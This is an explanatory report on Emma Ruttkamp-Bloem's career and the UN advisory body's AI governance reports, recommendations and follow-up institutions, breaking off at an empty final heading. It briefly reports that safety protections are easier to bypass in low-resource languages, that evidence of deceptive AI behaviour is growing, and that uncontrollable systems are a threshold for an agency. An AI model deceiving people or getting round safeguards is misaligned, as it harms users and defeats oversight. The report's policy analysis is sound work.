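# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

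## Who Ruttkamp-Bloem is and how the advisory body worked

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher of science and technology at the University of Pretoria who works mainly on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She chaired the expert group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. She joined the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. The body had 39 members and twelve months to work out how countries might govern AI together.

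The advisory body wrote two reports, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report, published in December 2023, set out principles. The final report, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations, some of which governments have since taken up. In these reports, "governance" includes technical standards, scientific assessments, funding and regular meetings between governments, as well as law. The members had no power to bind a state or a company, only to advise, so any influence their reports had came largely from who they were and how they had done the work.

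### A philosopher in UNESCO's committees

Ruttkamp-Bloem is a logician, philosopher of science and ethicist. Her profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists subjects including social robots, autonomous weapons, fair and transparent machine learning, and whether a machine could be a moral agent. She has also studied how machine learning affects scientific discovery and the way scientists justify their findings.

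She does her AI work at the Centre for AI Research (CAIR), where she leads the ethics group. CAIR, a network of research groups at South African universities, aims to build the country's capacity for AI research. In 2020 it had nine groups at six universities, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). At the time, she credited the network with giving her room to develop AI ethics as a discipline in South Africa.

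That announcement marked her appointment to the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), an independent panel of 18 experts that advises UNESCO. She joined for a four-year term as its only South African member. She was its rapporteur by 2022 and its chair by the time she sat on the advisory body.

COMEST also contributed to the origin of the UNESCO Recommendation by preparing a preliminary study on AI ethics in 2019. In November of that year, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, decided that the agency should draw up a global standard. The Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts to write the draft, and they elected Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair. They started in March 2020 with a 24-month mandate, but had only until September to produce a text. In Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair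 Unesco expert group on AI*, she said she thought her most important task was to get every member's contribution into the document. She later gave an example of this in the Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview for a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, saying that starting from values had let in perspectives that a purely European approach would have missed.

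UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It is soft law, a set of agreed norms that no court can enforce, so its effect depends on what each government does with it. Ruttkamp-Bloem stayed involved after its adoption. The World Science Forum's 2022 biography, *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, places her in the expert group working on implementation, and her UN biography credits her with a significant part in developing the tools for it. The best known of these tools is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments can use to find gaps in their laws, skills and infrastructure.

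Alongside her UNESCO work, she was a member of the African Union's high-level panel on emerging technologies and of an ethics roundtable at its development agency. She also joined the task team for a study of AI, robotics and human rights that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had ordered. She advises companies too, and the boards she has sat on include one at SAP, the German software firm.

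It is partly uncertain which of these posts she still holds in December 2026. The biographies that name her as chair of COMEST, including one at HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, all date from the period when the advisory body existed. The membership list in UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) covers only 2024 and 2025. Her chairmanship can therefore be stated safely only for 2023 and 2024. The evidence that she heads Pretoria's philosophy department and leads the CAIR group comes from the same biographies. One sign of newer work is philosopher Fabio Tollon's CV on the University of Edinburgh website, which includes publications from 2025 and lists about $343,000 for a UNESCO Chair in "AI for Community Resilience" together with Ruttkamp-Bloem. A UNESCO Chair is a university programme of research and teaching that carries the agency's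 name.

### The mandate and the members

Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. He announced its creation on 26 October 2023. Under its terms of reference, the body was to write two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse the options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go as far as detailed proposals for a new international agency.

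The terms of reference allowed the members to design an agency with real powers, but two other clauses gave them good reason not to. The members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Such an agency would almost certainly have infringed on some of those prerogatives, and in the end the members did not recommend one.

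Guterres chose the members from names put forward by governments and from a public call for candidates. There were more than 2,000 nominations, roughly fifty for every seat. The terms of reference required a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists 39 members from 33 countries. Some notices give 38 because they don't count the member Secretary. The terms of reference provided for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", and the 39th name on the UN's list is Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, listed without a country.

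Gill's position was unusual because he held one of the 39 seats and his office housed the small secretariat that supported the members. Donors funded the secretariat from outside the UN's regular budget. The office also ran the surveys and some of the consultation visits. It probably had more influence on the work than one seat would suggest, but the reports give no way to measure how much.

*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), which the United Nations released with the announcement, lists each member's post. Academics and researchers were the largest group, at about fifteen. Serving politicians and officials included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and He Ruimin, the Singapore government's chief AI officer. Members from industry included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of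 Sony. Campaigners and funders included Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks. Another member, Paolo Benanti, is a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at a pontifical university in Rome. Of the official biographies, only Ruttkamp-Bloem's mentions a philosophy department.

Six members appear in the notice under African countries:

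| Member | Country | Post in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Abeba Birhane | Ethiopia | Senior adviser on AI accountability, Mozilla Foundation |
| Mohamed Farahat | Egypt | Legal consultant; vice-chair in the North African Internet Governance Forum |
| James Manyika | Zimbabwe | Senior vice-president, Google-Alphabet |
| Seydina Moussa Ndiaye | Senegal | Lecturer, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University |
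| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | South Africa | Professor, University of Pretoria |
| Philip Thigo | Kenya | Adviser to the Kenyan government |

The country column does not always match where a person works. Manyika was an executive at one of the largest American technology companies. Birhane worked for an American foundation and taught in Dublin. That leaves four members whose listed work was in Africa, about a tenth of the body.

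Manyika was also a co-chair, alongside Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The two co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament. The final report lists Ruttkamp-Bloem as a member, with no office beside her name.

At least four of the advisory body's 39 members, including Ruttkamp-Bloem, had already worked on the UNESCO standard, so the body was unlikely to develop its ethics from scratch. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist in Saudi Arabia's consultative assembly, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had both served in the UNESCO drafting group. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University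 in Sweden, belonged to UNESCO's group on implementation.

### How the members made a report

The work went fast. The members delivered the interim report in under two months, consulted for five months, and then wrote the final report in under three. They organised the first stage around five working groups, which the annex of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) names as follows:

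- Opportunities and Enablers
- Risks and Challenges
- Interoperability (making different countries' rules work together)
- Alignment with Norms and Values
- International Institutions

Ten themes cut across the groups, among them ethics, equity, gender, open-source software and the future of work. The annex does not list each group's members. Ruttkamp-Bloem's UN biography does not say which group she was in, and no other public record of it has turned up. Given her background, the group on norms and values is the obvious guess.

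The interim report ended with a list of questions for outsiders, including practical ones such as how to share computing power fairly between countries. Among the harder questions were what should trigger a "red line", a ban on some kind of AI research or use, and who would enforce it.

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) describes how the members gathered answers. They received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, held more than a hundred online discussions among themselves and with others, and met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. They also ran 18 "deep dives", sessions on a single subject with outside specialists, which drew more than 500 experts in all.

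The annex lists 19 deep-dive sessions, one more than the 18 given in the main text. They took place between 29 March and 24 May 2024 and covered 15 subjects, with three sessions on peace and security and two each on agriculture and standards. Finance was among the topics planned in the interim report but had no session of its own. Children, gender and faith-based views each had one, though they were not among the planned sectoral topics.

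Members and UN staff also travelled. The final report lists 47 outside engagements between January and May 2024, from the World Economic Forum in Davos to a forum of academics from the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and South Africa. The report labels 17 of the 47 as Europe or Eastern Europe and two as Africa. The European ones include a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some of the events labelled "global" will have included African governments, so the imbalance in who was heard was smaller than these counts suggest, but it was still large for a body whose members complained that much of the world had no part in discussions of AI governance.

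The survey of risks had a better spread of respondents. Gill's office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, at the members' request, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. Half were nationals of Western countries, by the UN's grouping, and 19% were African, including 11 South Africans. Among all respondents, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months, and the African respondents were the most worried. The office invited its own contacts and those of the members, and added people from less represented regions as it went, so the result is best read as the opinion of a well-connected circle. The survey also overlaps with the other consultations, because some invitees had taken part in the deep dives.

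The advisory body heard many views in a short time, but we can't tell from the number of meetings and submissions how much those views changed the text. The members wrote that the final report "has many authors" and could not reflect every view they had heard.

### What a member's name on the report means

According to both reports, the members served in their personal capacity, so Crampton did not commit Microsoft to anything and Al Olama did not commit the United Arab Emirates. Members kept their seats when they changed jobs. The final list includes Artigas, who left the Spanish government during the year, and the researcher Nazneen Rajani, who left the AI company Hugging Face to found her own firm.

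Because members served in a personal capacity, a Russian academic, an American consultant and two Chinese professors could sign the same document without clearing it with their governments. It also meant that no government had agreed to anything. Serving in a personal capacity doesn't remove a member's own interests. An executive at a company that builds AI, for example, still has a stake in how strictly governments regulate it.

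The other condition is that each report represents a "majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The statement lists no votes or dissenters. Readers can infer that most members accepted most of the text, but not who argued for a given recommendation or who accepted it reluctantly.

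The members of the UN AI Advisory Body seem to have disagreed, or at least hesitated, over whether to keep to what seemed feasible or to aim higher. They write in the closing pages of their report that they "resolved to do both", but they don't say there who took which side.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's membership is good evidence that she broadly agreed with the two reports, but it shows little about her more specific views or contributions. Any of the other 38 members or the secretariat could have written a sentence about ethics or Africa, even if it sounds like her. Her role at UNESCO is clearer because she led the drafting there, but 24 experts worked on that text too before it reached the member states.

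## What the two reports proposed and what governments adopted

The advisory body's interim report listed the work that an international system for governing AI should do, up to and including enforcement, but left open who would do it. The final report asked for less. It recommended seven measures, none of which would bind a state or a company. By late 2026, governments had created at least two of them, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance, in forms close to those proposed.

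### Principles and functions

The members set out five principles for any new institution in the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023):

1. Inclusion: all countries take part in governing AI, and people everywhere share its benefits.
2. Public interest: governments set rules for AI instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves.
3. Data: countries develop rules for AI alongside rules for data, and promote data commons, which are shared pools of data.
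4. Participation: new and existing institutions form a network that all states can accept, and involve companies, researchers and civil society.
5. International law: AI governance rests on the UN Charter, human rights law and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 17 goals for 2030.

Most of this is general enough that few governments would object. The members went furthest under the second principle, where they wrote that states needed to enforce "binding norms" consistently.

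The seven functions are more specific. The members ranked them by institutional "hardness", a term they didn't define but which seems to mean how much authority an institution would need to carry them out:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and how it will affect societies.
2. Make countries' rules compatible and tie them to international norms, through a framework that UN members endorse.
3. Develop and harmonise standards for safety and risk management.
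4. Help people to develop and use AI across borders, for example through rules on testing and liability.
5. Share skilled people, computing power and data in support of the SDGs.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms, some of which might have to be legally binding.

The members also divided this work into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up: six to twelve months for scientific assessment, two to three years for negotiating new norms, and 36 months each for enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity that included "off-switches". Those 36 months, counted from the interim report, end in December 2026. Neither of the bodies that governments have created can do any of these last three tasks.

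### The seven recommendations

In the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body recommended:

1. a scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
2. a policy dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern AI
3. a standards exchange to compare technical standards and find gaps
4. a network of centres that build AI skills and capacity
5. a global fund for countries that lack computing power, data or training
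6. a global framework for the data that developers use to train AI
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six

The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines and regions, serving as volunteers in their personal capacity. They would mostly collect and explain existing research rather than do their own. Each year they would publish a survey of AI, noting where scientists agree and where more research is needed. They would also publish quarterly digests on how AI could serve the SDGs, and extra reports when new risks appeared. One model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments inform the yearly UN climate conferences. But the advisory body's members thought no existing panel suited AI well enough to copy.

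The panel's findings on risk would help set the agenda of the policy dialogue. Governments would meet twice a year alongside existing UN events, perhaps once on opportunities and once on risks. They would present their national approaches, then hear from companies and civil society. They could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. The members hoped that regular meetings would build trust between rival states and might eventually lead to new agreements. They called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable".

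A permanent forum would also be steadier than the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The summits had helped 20 to 30 countries agree on AI safety, but the group kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the first summit's declaration but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later.

The proposed standards exchange would bring together representatives of the main international standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. By mid-2024 the standards organisations had adopted 117 standards related to AI, up from three in 2018, but common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. The exchange would take technical advice from the panel, and ethical and legal advice from the dialogue. It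 would not write standards itself, but an agency could later use the agreed ones to check developers' compliance.

The AI office would coordinate this work. It would report to the Secretary-General and borrow some of its staff from other UN bodies. In its first year it would help recruit the panel, run the dialogue and set up the standards exchange, and it would report to governments every quarter. The members argued that one small office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each body. They also wanted the UN to take a consistent position on AI, which would be hard while dozens of its agencies worked on the subject separately.

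### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members did not recommend an international AI agency, but the final report ends with several pages on what one might do. Such an agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations. In their consultations, the members had found no convincing case for an agency with enforcement powers, and little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. Respondents also pointed out that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations for the agency to enforce.

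The members also doubted that existing agencies were good models. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees, backed by inspections, that they won't build weapons. It can do this partly because states control much of the material, and because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected neither to be true of AI weapons. They saw a similar problem with the UN's civil aviation agency, since it is easy to tell civilian aircraft from military ones but much harder to separate civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI. They found more to learn from the Financial Action Task Force, which has no treaty behind it but whose reviews harm the reputation of countries that ignore its standards on money laundering.

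In November 2024, co-chair Carme Artigas also argued that existing treaties and organisations already cover much of the ground, and that a new agency would require a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*). Her examples were the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property. This argument is weaker than the one in the final report, where the members wrote that no UN body deals with AI comprehensively. It is also more permanent, because if existing institutions are enough, greater risks would not necessarily change the answer, whereas the members said that their own answer could change.

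They named three developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024

The members recognised that governments might respond too late if they waited for such a threat to appear. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question and that governments share information about incidents through the dialogue. However, they did not explain how to measure these thresholds, and they left states to decide whether to start negotiations.

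### What the critics wanted

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) agreed with the body's members that a few companies and states held too much power over AI while its harms fell unevenly. But he thought their remedies did not follow from this. He asked why, if concentration was the problem, they wanted countries to make their rules compatible, which mainly seemed to help multinational companies, and why they did not mention competition law.

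The final report has a reasonable answer to the first question. Small firms in developing countries had told the members that inconsistent standards raised their costs, and the members feared that countries without a common approach would compete by weakening their rules. The members did less on competition law, which they listed as a possible subject for workshops and otherwise left to national and regional authorities.

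Kaye's other main complaint was about human rights. He praised the fifth principle but found it vague, and he was surprised that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office. He also objected that it left out the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe what states and companies should do about harm caused by business. The members corrected both omissions in the final report, which gives the human rights office a part in the policy dialogue and the standards exchange and briefly cites the Guiding Principles. But Kaye had wanted a central role for the office, and the members made it one of many participating agencies.

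In *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch accused the members of a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. It argued that efficiency gains cannot simply outweigh violations of human rights, and that the claims about poverty, hunger and climate were mostly marketing. It also regarded talk of an existential threat from AI as a distraction from present harms.

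The members kept their framing in the final report but tested some of its optimism. Gill's office surveyed more than 120 experts from 38 countries about AI's likely benefits. About seven in ten thought AI would probably have a major positive impact on science in richer countries within three years, but about two in three expected no positive impact on inequality in that time. These answers support some of AlgorithmWatch's doubts about broad promises. The survey covered only benefits, so it does not show whether they outweigh the harms.

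AlgorithmWatch also called the seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of them relied on observation, soft law or self-regulation. It accepted that a global treaty was not feasible at the time, but wanted the members to study existing binding laws and show other countries how to adapt them. The closest proposal in the final report was that the AI office keep a collection of laws and policies from around the world. Some other respondents asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth", which the members recorded in the final report but did not propose.

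These critics were right that the recommendations leave a large gap, and Artigas described it too. According to the automatic transcript of an August 2024 press conference in UNOG Newsroom's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), she said that the global deficit was in accountability and in the transparency of private companies' research, which they have no obligation to publish. None of the seven recommendations would require companies to publish it. The members' defence is that they looked for steps that could realistically be taken within a year. Governments' next actions suggest that the members judged the politics well.

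### From recommendations to institutions

On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In it they agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The advisory body's members had planned to publish their final report on 19 September, only three days earlier, which is too short a time for the published report to have shaped the agreement much. The interim report and the briefings that members gave governments while they were writing are likelier influences. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, traces the panel to the advisory body's proposal, but Artigas described the negotiations over the compact as a parallel process that the members did not follow as a group.

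Governments then took most of a year to settle the details, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). It probably would not have done so for a body with enforcement powers.

In a July 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the negotiators also limited both bodies to non-military AI. The members had likewise wanted their AI office to focus on civilian uses. But the clearest "red line" in the interim report was that machines should not target and harm people autonomously. Because that is a military issue, neither new body could address it under the draft's wording.

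António Guterres recommended 40 experts for the panel on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term that began on 12 February. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count* states that they must disclose conflicts of interest, a requirement that the advisory body's recommendation did not include. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported that their mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, as the advisory body had suggested.

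The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its term began. According to the United Nations (2026), the experts assessed seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. They warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

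Governments had less than a week to read the preliminary report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, more than 1,000 organisations and delegations from 163 countries. That is several times the number of countries in the AI summits' core group. Kaye had hoped that people from outside government could chair such meetings, but according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

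The meeting's main written result was a summary by these co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. One was the view that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries benefit. The members had made both points in 2023, so the summary, which is not binding, is better evidence of wide agreement than of new thinking. IISD reported that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. Governments still have not agreed on answers to the interim report's questions about red lines.

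The new bodies differ from the recommendations mainly in how often they work and who supports them:

| | Recommended in 2024 | Created by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's size and term | 30–50 experts, initially for 3–5 years | 40 experts for three years |
| Choice of experts | Nominations by states and individuals, as for the advisory body | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
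| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports on new risks | Annual report and thematic briefs |
| Meetings of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Share practice, make rules compatible, report incidents voluntarily, discuss the panel's work | Discuss cooperation, share practice and lessons, hear the panel's report |
| Support | One AI office | Joint secretariat of four UN bodies for the dialogue |
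| Power to bind states or companies | None | None |

The change from six-monthly to yearly meetings matters most for incidents, because even six months is a long time to wait for news of a serious failure. The statement of purpose in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* does not mention incidents. Governments could still raise them under "lessons learned", but the members had wanted sharing incidents to be a separate task.

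The AI office exists only in part. The United Nations (2026) said in June that the Secretary-General's executive office, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies jointly support the Dialogue. The digital office does some of the work the members had in mind, but it covers more than AI and shares the Dialogue with the other three. Gill is now the Secretary-General's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies. The standards exchange was not one of the two bodies created in August 2025, but standards organisations may still have gone ahead with it, since the members had wanted them to lead it.

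The panel's first findings also reopen the question of an agency. Its co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing. He also said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, on their own or in the hands of malicious users. His warnings make AlgorithmWatch's dismissal of such risks in 2024 look less convincing. They also come close to the first of the advisory body's thresholds, the prospect of systems that nobody can control. The panel assesses evidence, but only governments can decide whether to begin talks on an agency. They next meet in the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and will have the panel's next annual report by then, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

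## What the reports offered the Global South

The final report links two problems of the Global South, the UN's loose term for most countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific outside the rich industrial states. These countries have little say over international rules for AI, and many lack the means to build or use it. The advisory body proposed to give them a place in the UN's new forums and to help them with "AI enablers", chiefly skilled people, computing power and data. The forums and a training network existed by late 2026, but the fund that was to pay for much of the help was still a proposal that February, when António Guterres last asked for money for it.

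### The 118 missing countries

The members' case for wider participation rests heavily on one count. The UN AI Advisory Body took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries were parties to each. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, belonged to none. The members called this a representation gap, and it follows regional lines closely:

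| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 | 0% |

These groups don't match the Global South exactly. Japan, for example, belongs to the Asia-Pacific group. Only six African countries took part in any of the initiatives, including South Africa, which took part as a member of the G20 group of large economies.

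The sample consists of the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, declarations from the first two AI summits, a statement by ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Several of these have restricted membership, so most countries were bound to be absent from them. The G7 is the most obvious example, but excluding its statement would change the counts little. Only the G7's seven members belong to all seven initiatives, as no other country could. Without the G7 statement, nine countries would belong to all the remaining initiatives and 118 would still belong to none.

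Leaving out UN agreements makes a much bigger difference. The sample excludes the UNESCO Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. The Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so including it would have cut the 118 to zero. The members disclosed the exclusion, and it made sense for a comparison of initiatives outside the UN. But the figure doesn't show that 118 countries had no part in any international agreement on AI.

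The members also excluded regional initiatives, and did not count a country as a party just because the African Union or the European Union was one. This hardly affects Europe, since the 118 include only one Eastern European country and no Western one. But an African government that worked on AI mainly through the African Union would count as absent. The rule is defensible, since a government has less influence through a shared seat than through its own. Some absences may also have been voluntary, because outsiders could sign up to initiatives such as the OECD principles. The members answered that open membership might not bring countries in fast enough.

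In another way, the count overstates participation. It includes countries that endorsed a text after others had written it, and 44 of the 75 countries that belonged to any initiative belonged to only one or two.

The members expected their analysis to be out of date within months, and part of it now is. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that ten African and twelve Asian countries helped found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026. Since only six African countries were in any of the original seven initiatives, at least four of those ten must be among the 118 countries that were in none. They now belong to an international AI organisation, but it too includes only some countries, and the members had warned that separate groupings could divide the world into incompatible systems of rules.

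### The arguments from fairness and effectiveness

The members argued that it is unfair for a few countries to decide how to govern a technology that affects everyone. They also thought that narrow membership distorts the agenda, and that the major initiatives had neglected subjects such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and discrimination against marginalised groups.

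This argument depends on the idea that people have a claim to help govern what affects them, which few would reject outright. The argument is weaker when it moves from people to governments, because international forums give seats to states, and a state can ignore its own minorities. Respondents to the interim report raised this problem when they pressed the members on how marginalised groups would be represented.

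A seat in a negotiation is less useful to a government that has not yet worked out its own policy. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), 59% of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84%.

The other argument is that rules will not work if only a few countries adopt them. Countries might compete to weaken their rules, and an incident in one country may result from decisions in another. The members added that any red line would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted it.

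This argument holds only if the missing countries can affect the outcome. That is doubtful for the most powerful systems, because few countries have companies that can build them, and an agreement among those countries would achieve most of what is needed. The members partly acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, noting that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive. The argument is stronger for cheap systems that spread everywhere.

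The UN's scientific panel has since provided some better evidence for it. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports the panel's finding that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. Anyone can exploit such a weakness, including people in rich countries, but speakers of those languages are the most likely to find it. This is a practical reason to include them in testing, though it is a stronger reason to involve linguists and engineers than ministers.

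Fairness seems the stronger argument for wider membership, since it would still apply if more members made negotiations slower. Effectiveness may be more persuasive to powerful states because it appeals to their own interests.

### Help with skills, computing power and data

In August 2024, Amandeep Singh Gill's office asked about 70 experts with relevant knowledge to rate 13 barriers facing poorer countries from 1 to 5. Poor technological and communications infrastructure came first with an average of 4.46, followed by lack of computing power with 4.44. Lack of international governance and standards came last with 3.71. The experts still thought it fairly important, but their answers suggest that a seat in a forum would help these countries less than better infrastructure would.

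The members gave examples of how uneven the resources are. By their count, no developing country hosted any of the world's 100 leading high-performance computing clusters, and only one African country hosted any of the top 300. They called this a rough measure, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. About half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Organisations in low- or middle-income countries received only 10% of the grants that foundations, mostly American, gave between 2018 and 2023 for AI projects serving the UN's development goals.

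Three of the seven recommendations were meant to narrow these gaps. The capacity development network would connect training and research centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. Public officials would learn how to govern AI, and students could take online courses or apply for fellowships. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could get access to computing time and data, then test their systems in controlled environments called "sandboxes". The members compared the network to a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, with sites in many countries. They noted that expensive computers sometimes sit idle, so the centres could share them by the hour.

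The global fund would provide shared computing power, data sets, testing tools and a library of AI models to countries that could not get them any other way. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money, equipment or services. The members estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. This would pay for little training of the most advanced models. The members knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, a fifth of their lower annual estimate. They had smaller models in mind for the fund, such as ones that would teach farmers in their own language.

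The data framework would provide shared definitions, standards and model contracts for AI training data. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws on commerce, would start the process. Countries would agree on how to record where training data came from. They would also encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on terms the group has set, while the owners keep their legal rights. The members hoped this would give local companies access to data they could not find at home. The framework would not create new rights over data, and its results would not have to be binding.

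The members thought it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get. They aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide", which means a minimum for every country rather than equality between them. They wrote that every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, but not necessarily computer scientists who can build their own models. They recognised that none of this works without reliable electricity and internet access. They supported calls for investment in both, but did not list either among the things the fund would pay for.

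The panel's brief largely supports this approach. The panel found that countries can develop AI capacity without building the most advanced models, and that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. But countries that reach the minimum level of capacity would still depend on foreign companies for the most capable systems. The proposals therefore do more to address exclusion from AI's benefits than to address the concentration of power, which the members had also criticised.

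### What Southern organisations asked for

Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank on digital policy, responded to the interim report before the members had worked out these proposals. *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance* endorsed the members' concerns about inequality and concentrated power, and supported their call for shared norms that UN member states would adopt. The think tank also wanted them to examine more closely what drives inequality and exploitation, and to say more about redress and redistribution.

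The members supported some redistribution. They wrote that advanced economies have a "duty" to help build AI capacity elsewhere, and the fund would move resources to those countries. But contributions would be voluntary, even for governments and companies that accepted the argument.

The members discussed data more than any other cause of inequality. Other respondents had complained that the interim report did not explain how companies' data practices threaten rights and concentrate wealth. In the final report, the members called the data market a "wild west" and criticised companies' exclusive contracts for data. They gave less attention to the people who label data and moderate content, mentioning their working conditions in a list of considerations but not in any recommendation.

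The reports offered least on redress. The members observed that AI governance mostly lacked remedies for harm, but none of their recommendations would give an injured person a way to claim one. Research ICT Africa's request on this point remained largely unmet.

Two years later, complaints about money had become more prominent. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that governments needed to carry out their commitments, with financing and measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026). The request was reasonable given how slowly the fund had advanced.

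### The fund and the network since 2024

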